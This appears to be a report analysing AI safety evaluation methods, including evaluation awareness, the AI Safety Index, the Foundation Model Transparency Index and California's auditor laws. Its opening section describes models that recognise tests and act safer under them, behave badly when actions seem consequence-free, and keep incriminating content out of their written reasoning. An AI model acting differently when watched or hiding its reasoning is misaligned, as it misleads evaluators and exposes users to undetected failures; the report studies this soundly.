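A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. The models' internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, but this alone doesn't show that the difference affects their behaviour.

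The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites two studies in which models that mentioned a test in their reasoning refused more often and got higher safety scores. The link could be partly a coincidence, since a blatantly harmful request both looks like a test and deserves a refusal. The paper also cites an experiment that avoids this problem, in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed how often models complied with harmful requests.

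By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that models behaved much the same whether or not their outputs described the situation as a test. Some of the disagreement may come from which kind of test a model suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes suspicion of a skill test, such as following a word limit, from suspicion of a safety test, and links the first to complying with the request. A study that combines the two could find no overall effect even if each had one.

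Where recognition does affect behaviour, the measured refusal rate is

refusal rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the share of prompts that the model takes for a test, a is its refusal rate on those prompts and b its refusal rate on the rest. Take a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it recognises 60% of the test prompts, it scores 95.4%. With real users, whom it never mistakes for testers, it refuses only 90%, so it fails more than twice as often as the score suggests. A rival that always refuses 94% would rank lower on the test, although it is safer in use.

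Keeping the questions secret, as AILuminate does, prevents a model from memorising them but not from recognising the style of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety scores can overstate how safe a model is. Scores can also understate safety, because a model may behave badly when it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

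Evaluators also cannot rely on models to say when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results can show. It also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. A new model that mentions tests less often may recognise fewer of them, or it may recognise them without writing that down. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, at least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

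## The AI Safety Index: grading companies by expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on matters that a model's test results reveal little about, such as whether the developer might ignore a bad result or punish an employee who reports it, and whether it has a plan for a model that is too dangerous to release. The summer edition, published in July 2026, covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and three Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

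The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. It wants the Index to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards.

### From 37 indicators to one score

The Index has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of what reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outsiders test a model before its release |
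| Current harms | 9 | How the company responded to serious incidents |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether the company sets measurable limits on risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Whether it has a plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Whether employees can safely report dangers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether it publishes the standing instructions it gives its chatbots |

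All but two of the indicators come from the previous edition. The new ones, serious incidents and military use, fall under current harms. The institute chose the companies partly by their Arena rankings in April 2026.

Staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mainly system cards, company policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. On 20 April they also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, nearly half of it about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

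The evidence goes into grading sheets that show the companies side by side. On biological and chemical weapons, for example, the entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 describes five kinds of test, including red-teaming by nine biology and two chemistry experts. Meta's entry notes that its Muse Spark model met the company's own "high risk" threshold before Meta added safeguards. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published nothing on this for the models covered.

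Seven reviewers read the sheets. Most are professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance, and each graded only the domains that matched their expertise. A reviewer gives each company one letter per domain and decides how much each indicator counts. The institute asks for absolute standards, so all nine companies could fail. It converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the domains:

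overall score = (sum of the six domain averages) / 6

The domains have equal weight but different numbers of indicators, so the indicators have unequal weight. If reviewers gave equal weight to all the indicators within a domain, each of the four on existential safety would count two and a half times as much as each of the ten on information sharing.

Reviewers may depart from that, which lets them mark a company down heavily for one very serious failure. This freedom also makes uneven treatment more likely. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral also seek defence work. But the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only when grading Anthropic.

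### A C+ for first place

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
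| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Some press reports got the order wrong. An AFP story on NDTV put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, when it was the other way round.

Even the three leaders had large gaps in their risk assessment. Almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used the model widely for some time before outside testing finished. The Future of Life Institute reports that no company ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The grading sheet for Google's Gemini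 3.1 Pro nevertheless mentions early results from an outside laboratory's uplift trial. Both can be true if that trial used an older model.

Companies got their lowest grades in existential safety. Reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher than the others only because they do more research and support outside researchers. Six companies got an F, so the grades in this domain do little to tell companies apart.

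Some of the reviewers' reasons are also disputed within the field. One argued that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". A researcher who thinks detection is a necessary first step could give Anthropic a better grade on the same evidence.

Ranking first in the Index doesn't make a company safe. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) points to a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the Index, told Krishan that this shows the flaw in red lines that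 restrict uses rather than outcomes.

### Recalculating the top three

Readers can check the arithmetic by converting the published letter grades back into numbers. Anthropic's six grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. The last column leaves out existential safety, for readers who think that domain is too speculative to grade.

| Company | Published score | Average of six letters | Average without existential safety |
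|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.80 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.26 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.14 |

The order stays the same. Judging by the letter grades, other weights wouldn't change it either, because Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's. But OpenAI has the best unrounded score in risk assessment, so it would come first if that domain carried nearly all the weight.

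Averaging a company's letter grades gives a lower score than the published one for all nine companies. This is because the institute averages the numbers before converting them to letters, and the conversion rounds down. A domain average of 2.69, for instance, becomes a C+, which is worth only 2.3.

The institute must be rounding each domain average down to a letter grade. If it rounded to the nearest letter, Meta's overall score could be at most 1.26, but its published score is 1.32.

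This rule affects the headlines. If scores were rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic's 2.66 would be a B-, xAI and DeepSeek would each get a D-, and only Mistral would fail. The Future of Life Institute isn't entirely consistent, giving OpenAI a C in the results table and a C+ in the text. It also describes a coarser scale, without pluses or minuses, on the Index's web page. The numerical scores are therefore more informative than the letters, particularly at the bottom, where an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7.

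Very small differences in score don't mean much, though. Z.ai scores 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, but its letter grades average lower, at 0.57 against 0.68.

### What secret grades hide

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate Cohen's kappa or even the raw percentage of agreement. A published C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F.

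How much this matters depends on how much the reviewers disagree. If four reviewers grade each domain independently, and their grades for a company have a standard deviation of one full letter, the standard error is 1/√4 = 0.5 for a domain average and 0.5/√6, or about 0.20, for the overall score across six domains. For the difference between two companies it is about 0.29, slightly more than OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind. The real uncertainty in the ranking is probably smaller, because a strict reviewer marks both companies down, but we would need the individual grades to calculate how much smaller.

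Confidentiality may make reviewers more willing to give a failing grade to a company that funds research in their field. The institute could publish each reviewer's grades without the reviewer's name, which would keep most of that protection and let outsiders measure how much the reviewers agree.

Outsiders can check the Index's whistleblowing policy scores for errors, which they can't do with the panel's grades. The institute's own staff scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 points and published every score. Anthropic averages 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other company gets more than 1.0. Google has 10 for each of the four points on AI safety, but the table gives its average for that group as 9. If the mistake is in that average and not in one of the four scores, correcting it would raise Google's overall average to 5.8 and put it ahead of Anthropic.

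### Grading what companies choose to publish

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also can't always tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little about good ones. For example, companies rarely reveal how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the Index doesn't grade that spending.

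The institute says it chose indicators for which public evidence shows real differences between companies. It also uses investigative journalism to find out what companies haven't disclosed, which sometimes works well. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably, but reviewers lowered Meta's governance grade because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids the person bound by it to criticise the company.

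But journalists watch some companies more closely than others. Nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and the reviewers disagreed about whether that counted in the companies' favour. Independent audits, which an Illinois law will require of large developers every year, could provide evidence that doesn't depend on leaks.

### Mistral and the case for open models

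Mistral objects that the Index is unfair to companies that release open-weight models. It argues in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need, and that models open to outside scrutiny are a check on the power of a few companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without a reply.

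Tegmark's answer explains some missing evidence but doesn't address Mistral's objection, which is fair for some indicators. For example, the Index grades companies on whether they stop users from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. Openness also benefits safety research, but the Index covers this only in part, through an indicator on support for outside researchers.

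The objection is much weaker for the rest of the Index. An open-weight developer can still test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and has more reason to, because it can't recall the copies. It can also publish a safety framework. Meta's framework, for example, requires safeguards on open-weight models to withstand further training by an attacker. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which ask companies to set limits on severe risks, but it hasn't published a framework.

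The ranking doesn't fully separate companies with open models from those with closed ones either. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which also release open models, both scored higher than xAI, whose models Krishan describes as closed.

### Three Chinese companies, one set of advice

Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary safety policies than American ones, partly because they deal with regulators instead. Chinese law requires them to file details of their algorithms, assess security before launch and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 5% of turnover. An index based mainly on public documents could easily miss work that a company did for its regulator.

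To reduce this bias, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. These rules explain only part of the gap. The institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI, so the law can't explain why reviewers found so few tests for those dangers.

The advice to the three Chinese companies is less careful. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all received the same three recommendations, word for word. In one, the companies are criticised for lacking a clear whistleblowing channel "even absent reported incidents". Yet elsewhere the reviewers accuse Alibaba of retaliating against a whistleblower, and the grading sheet describes the reporting rules in the company's code of ethics. A company that wanted to improve would have trouble deciding what to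 do from such advice.

### An advocate as referee

The institute has long called for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, as Axios points out, and several of its reviewers are known for similar views. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and they volunteered their time. But a reviewer with no financial stake can still have firm opinions about policy. One of the index's indicators is a company's stance on AI safety laws, and one of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

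If the panel is stricter than other experts would be, the effect is probably largest in existential safety. Leaving that domain out raises the top three scores but doesn't change their order, so the panelists' shared outlook gives more reason to doubt that the grades should be so low than to doubt which company comes first.

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are harder to defend. One gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey, and the other for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the chief executive of Z.ai signed it. The institute's website lists the statement as one of the institute's projects, so the institute is partly grading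 companies on their support for its own campaign.

The effect on the scores is small. If the indicators within the domain are weighted equally, each of the two makes up a sixtieth of the overall score. Going from an F to an A on both would add about 0.13 points, far too little to lift Meta to third place. But the survey indicator alone could account for Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba Cloud, because Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba Cloud didn't.

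There is a reasonable case for counting the survey. The institute publishes the answers in full, so a company that responds tells the public something new. The answers can also improve a company's scores elsewhere in the Index. Google DeepMind, for example, has no public whistleblowing policy but scored well on whistleblowing, largely because it described its internal policy in the survey.

The statement is different, because a company could test its models carefully, protect whistleblowers and still oppose a ban. The institute could list the signatories without counting their signatures towards a safety grade.

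### SaferAI's criteria and AI Lab Watch's records

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, rates and ranks published safety frameworks. The Index takes its four safety-framework indicators from SaferAI and draws on the evidence SaferAI collected, but it doesn't use SaferAI's scores.

The four indicators follow the order in which a company would deal with a danger. It has to identify the risk, decide how much risk is acceptable, choose safeguards, and make somebody responsible for the decision. The second indicator requires a rule that the company must have a certain safeguard in place if a model reaches a certain result on a test.

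Most frameworks either set measurable thresholds or say which safeguards are required when a model crosses them, but not both. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI sets numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control without saying which safeguards follow when a model exceeds them. OpenAI matches its danger levels with required safeguards but describes most of the levels in words, so outsiders can't easily tell when a model has reached one.

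The companies also have very different definitions of the harm they want to prevent. One of Anthropic's two frameworks starts at more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage, and xAI's starts at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind gives no figures.

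SaferAI's ratings and the panel's grades therefore assess the same documents. A reviewer's letter grade doesn't show which practices are missing, but it has an advantage when a framework looks complete on paper, because it can reflect the reviewer's doubt that the company will follow it. Reviewers noted, for instance, that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards.

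Anyone can compare the panel's ranking with SaferAI's, which is the nearest thing to a check on whether other experts agree with the panel. But close agreement would be weaker evidence than if the rankings were independent, because both use the same indicators and much of the same evidence, so anything SaferAI missed could mislead the panel too.

The Index also relies on AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman that assessed what AI companies were doing to prevent catastrophes. The existential safety domain uses the site's list of technical safety research. Stein-Perlman also ran AISafetyClaims.org, which examined companies' safety claims. As of July 2026, he had not updated either site since September 2025.

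The institute filled the gap by adding newer research, as well as companies that AI Lab Watch had never covered. Without the newer research, a company that had done most of its safety work since September 2025 would have seemed to have done little. A tracker run by one person is cheap to run and can be very detailed, but nobody else is responsible for keeping it current.

### Has the Index changed the companies?

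The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of the index, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The number of companies graded grew from six to nine. In early December 2026, the institute's homepage still listed the July 2026 edition, whose evidence was by then six months old.

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. More than half of them had answered it, though hardly any had been interested at first, and he took this as a sign that they care. He has an interest in saying that the survey has an impact, and the article quotes no company that confirms it.

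Participation has also stopped growing. Cumming reports that five of the eight companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition. Five of nine answered for the next edition. xAI answered for the December edition but not for the next one.

The Index's effect on whistleblowing policies is harder to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the nine companies with a public policy, and both updated theirs in early 2026. An employee who wanted a better policy could have used the Index to argue for one. But the companies may also have been responding to new laws in California and Illinois, which require them to protect employees who report catastrophic risks and to give them an anonymous channel.

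The wording of the companies' documents suggests that the laws had more influence. Meta is developing a procedure for reporting any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that appears in both laws. Anthropic's limit of 50 deaths or $1 billion matches California's definition of a catastrophic risk and appears in a document called the Frontier Compliance Framework.

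By contrast, companies have done little about several points that the Index scores but those laws, as the institute summarises them, don't mention. All nine got 0 both for measuring how well their whistleblowing system works and for checking for retaliation in the year after an investigation. This is only weak evidence against the Index's influence, since the companies may have started from an even lower level on other points.

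Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is the clearest improvement in the latest edition. The company published a more detailed framework in April 2026, reported more tests of its new model and answered the survey. Changes like these earn higher grades in the Index, but Meta had other reasons to make them. Reviewers noticed that its attitude to AI risks changed after a leadership reshuffle, and legal deadlines in the United States and the EU were approaching. Meta's grade rose from D to D+, but part of its rise in the ranking came from the two companies it overtook, whose grades fell.

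OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may mean even less. Its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary, and a new reviewer and two new indicators could easily shift a score by that much.

### Broken promises to pause

Over the same period, the four companies with the best safety-framework grades weakened their pledges to pause development if a model became too dangerous for its existing safeguards.

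| Company | What happened to the pledge | Safety frameworks grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promised to pause on its own, but now only considers a pause if competitors do the same | B- |
| OpenAI | Can now adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Dropped its pledge to pause on its own | C |
| Meta | Dropped its pledge to pause on its own | C- |

The descriptions of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta come from Nong's interview with Krishan. OpenAI's framework allows such adjustments only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, OpenAI announces them publicly, and its safeguards remain stricter than its competitors'. That version of the framework dates from April 2025, so OpenAI's change came before the last three editions of the Index.

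One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Even so, Anthropic kept first place and its overall C+. Its framework is still the most detailed, and it added a promise to have outsiders check about once a year whether it follows its procedures. Perhaps these strengths made up for the weaker pledge, or most reviewers gave the pledge little weight. Readers could tell which if the index published scores for each indicator.

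DeepSeek and Mistral have no framework at all and got an F. It makes sense to grade them below Anthropic, but an index that severely punished every retreat would give companies a reason not to promise anything, because a company that never promised to pause can't be marked down for breaking that promise. The institute could avoid this by publishing a separate list of the promises each company has kept, changed or dropped.

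By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support it. But the Future of Life Institute points out that these offers depend on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. They also leave open what would trigger the pause and who would decide when it ends.

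The reviewers want each company to promise to stop regardless of what its competitors do. A company could reply that if only the most careful developer stops, less careful ones will take the lead. Tegmark partly agrees. He told Krishan that people at the companies feel trapped, because a company that stops alone will lose to its competitors. He said that only binding standards for everyone can work. If so, a better grade is too small a reward to make a company keep a promise to pause.

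## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: repeated scoring of disclosure

The AI Safety Index relies on experts' overall judgments of each company. A Stanford-led team grades some of the same companies more narrowly, on whether they have published each of 100 specific facts about their main model. Every answer is yes or no, so readers can see where a company lost points. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced the first edition, says the aim is to get developers to share more, and two later editions make it possible to check whether they did.

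### From a question to a point

In the latest edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its safety tests; and 36 cover how people use it. One indicator is whether the company discloses the energy it used to build the model, and another is whether it names the outsiders who tested the model for risks. Each indicator is worth one point and has notes on what counts as an answer.

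Two members of the team score every indicator separately, then discuss any differences until they agree. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scorers disagreed on 138 of 1,300 verdicts, an agreement rate of 89.4%. In that first round, companies earned about 31% of the points. Two scorers who awarded points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.75. That is good agreement, and outsiders can't calculate a comparable figure for the AI Safety Index. But both scorers belong to the team that wrote the indicators, so they may misread them in the same way. They also judge whether a statement answers the question, not whether it is true.

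Each company then receives its scores, with reasons, and can contest them. In 2023 it had two weeks to object. Since 2024 the team has discussed scores with companies by email and in video meetings. During this stage in 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. Their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. The figures don't separate successful objections from new information. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company makes.

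### Why the average rose and fell

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the evidence | The team | The companies | Seven companies; the team for the other six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Lowest and highest scores | 12 and 54 | 33 and 85 | 14 and 95 |
| Scorers' first-round agreement | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The latest edition listed in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is from December 2025. The standard deviation of scores rose from 14 points in 2024 to about 24 in 2025.

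The indicators and the standard for earning a point stayed the same from 2023 to 2024, so they can't explain the 21-point rise. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) attributes an average of 14.2 points per company to previously unpublished information. About 2 more points come from the absence of Cohere and Inflection, two low scorers that declined to take part.

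That leaves roughly 5 points for information that was already public. Companies writing their own reports knew where to find it, and some had also released newer models with different documentation. Outside searchers miss a lot. When the team and an AI agent searched for evidence on the same six companies in 2025, the agent found more than the people on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the people found more on an average of eight.

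Most of the drop from 58 to 40 in 2025 comes from scoring different companies, as we can see by changing the group one step at a time. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) nevertheless cites the drop as evidence that disclosure has declined.

| Step | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| Leave out the five that the team didn't score in 2025 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
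| Use the 2025 scores of the remaining nine | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Add Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI | 40.7 | −8.5 |

(The 2025 paper gives two different scores each for Anthropic and Meta. These calculations use 46 and 31, which fit the published average.)

The change of companies therefore accounts for about 11 of the 17 points. The other 6 reflect both real changes in disclosure and changes in method. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. The team also made several indicators stricter, and Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing their own reports. Among the seven companies that wrote one in both years, the average fell by only 2 points, from 56 to 54. But IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while the other five lost points.

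To separate the effect of the new indicators from real changes in disclosure, the team would have to score the 2025 models on the old indicators too.

### What companies published when asked

The new disclosures in the 2024 edition are better evidence of the index's influence than any of these averages. The 14 companies disclosed 233 pieces of new information, covering an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Writer revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the first model card for its Jurassic-2 model. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

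New disclosures are easier to trace to the index than a higher average score, which can rise without any new disclosure, for instance because low scorers drop out. The newly disclosed information wasn't public before the team wrote to the company, and it then appeared in a report written for the team or in documents updated during the process. Three companies were scored on the same model in both years, so a better-documented new model can't explain their gains. Those gains were very uneven, with AI21 Labs rising 50 points, Meta 6 and OpenAI 1.

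Developers might have published some of this information anyway. A few told the team that they took part because their customers wanted to know how transparent the products were. Five of the 19 companies the team contacted didn't submit a report, so the 14 that did were probably more willing to disclose than most.

The count also includes some weak answers. Companies disclosed the most new information about labour, largely because several said they used no data workers. About 34 of the 233 disclosures earned no point. When asked who had created its training data, AI21 Labs replied that most internet users are wealthy, younger and male, and live in industrialised countries.

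It is less clear whether companies responded to the previous year's bad publicity or just to being asked. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an audit of face recognition systems. Three systems criticised in an earlier study had since become more equally accurate across demographic groups, while two that the study hadn't covered still had large gaps in accuracy. In the transparency index, by contrast, the six companies new in 2024 averaged 57.5, only a point below the eight that had been graded before. This suggests that the request mattered more than the earlier grade, although 14 companies are too few to prove it.

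### Answers that companies stopped giving

Only seven of the 23 companies contacted for the 2025 edition wrote a report, and all seven had done so before. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had given earlier. AI21 Labs first disclosed its carbon emissions in 2024 but gave no figure for its next model. OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power, and Meta gave the type of chip it had used but not how many.

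A disclosure describes one model, so a company has to decide again whether to publish one for each new model. The AI21 Labs case shows that a disclosure obtained by the index can lapse within two years. The scores of the six companies that appear in all three editions are harder to interpret.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
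| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

AI21 Labs and Amazon, which started lowest, kept most of their gains despite the stricter indicators. Meta and OpenAI fell furthest, but they had gained little in 2024, so the index's fading influence does not explain most of their decline. Other pressures probably matter more for them. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to describe training data, and to companies' belief that their computing resources give them a competitive advantage.

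The index still had some effect in 2025. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose how they protect their models from theft, and the team says some did so because of the index. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the White House they would take such precautions, and found that 11 had published nothing about the precautions by the end of 2024.

The team expected the EU's AI Act to bring more disclosure about training data, because it requires developers to publish a summary of that data. But *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one as of March. The Act's penalties didn't apply until August, so this is weak evidence of what an enforced law can achieve.

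### Thin answers and equal weights

On a yes-or-no indicator, a barely adequate answer earns the same point as a thorough one. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported training its model on 768 chips of one kind and 2,048 of another. A year later it gave a total of "about 1,500 processors" and a rough split between manufacturers, and received the same score for that item. Companies can also concentrate on the easy points. In 2024, 12 of 14 described their model's risks, but only four had tested for deliberate misuse.

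Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they usually rounded half-points up and that companies can game the index. In 2024 each company chose which of its models the team would score, so it could pick the best-documented one. For 2025, the team tightened several indicators. For example, a company no longer earns a point for saying its model is capable of "text generation" and now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The team also publishes the full answers so readers can judge their quality.

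Raters can instead grade the quality of each answer. Blankvoort and colleagues graded five published summaries of training data this way. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model, got straight A's, and only the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. Grades are more informative than a yes or no, but scorers would probably agree on them less often.

Weighting every indicator equally is also hard to defend in principle. A company gets as much credit for publishing its organisation chart as for reporting its safety tests before release. But the ranking doesn't depend much on this choice. The 2025 paper groups most of the indicators into 15 topics, and giving each topic equal weight leaves the top four in the same order, though Amazon moves ahead of Google and Meta ahead of DeepSeek.

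How the index's indicators are weighted matters more to a reader who cares mainly about safety. OpenAI scored 35 overall to Writer's 72, but it disclosed more than Writer about both risks and safeguards.

| Company | Overall score | Risk indicators met, out of 5 | Safeguard indicators met, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 4 |
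| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 4 |

### Disclosure is not safety

Even these ten indicators measure what a company discloses about safety, not how safe its model is. A company earns the point for risk thresholds by publishing them, even if they are so lax that no model would reach them. It can also earn a point for publishing the results of a safety test its model failed. A company that is careful about safety but discloses nothing earns no points.

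Bommasani and colleagues agree that transparency isn't the same as responsibility, and they warn that companies may use it to distract from more important questions. They defend transparency as a way for customers, researchers and governments to hold companies to account. A company should therefore earn the point for disclosing a failure, because outsiders can act on the information, but only if somebody reads the disclosure and can check it.

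In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies in the index published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at launch. Only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell how much this overlap raised the published scores.

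### Are open developers favoured?

Developers of open-weight models have had a higher average score than other developers in all three editions. BigCode, an open project backed by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, scored highest in 2024. One member of the index team disclosed that he had worked on projects connected with BigCode.

But releasing a model's weights directly earns only one point. The open developers' lead in 2025 also comes from two companies, IBM and AI21 Labs. The five open developers averaged 50, compared with 35 for the eight closed ones, but their median score was lower, at 32 compared with 37. Developers that release weights may also disclose too little about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

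The main published critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023), argues that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Lambert defines transparency as "openness in good faith", which a company can't achieve by filling in a form. The critique also appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models and so has an interest in how the index treats them.

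The critics are right that many indicators suit a company with customers better than a research project that releases its model and data and can't tell who uses them. The 2025 edition leaves out nonprofit and academic developers because their practices differ from those of companies. This avoids some unfair comparisons, but the ranking therefore can't show how much more a fully open project discloses.

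The team has since partly addressed the critics' concerns. The 2025 indicators include whether outsiders could reproduce a model's training data, and a company can no longer claim that others can repeat its tests unless it publishes the code and prompts. The team thanked Lambert and two other outside researchers for reviewing the new indicators.

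## California's register of AI auditors: checking those who check

A developer earns points for transparency by publishing a claim, whether or not it is true. An outside auditor with access to the company's files could check the claim, but then everyone else has to decide whether to trust the auditor. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, California is the first US state to regulate who may audit AI.

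On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 makes auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, in which the state designates auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Neither law requires any company to have an audit.

### What counts as an audit

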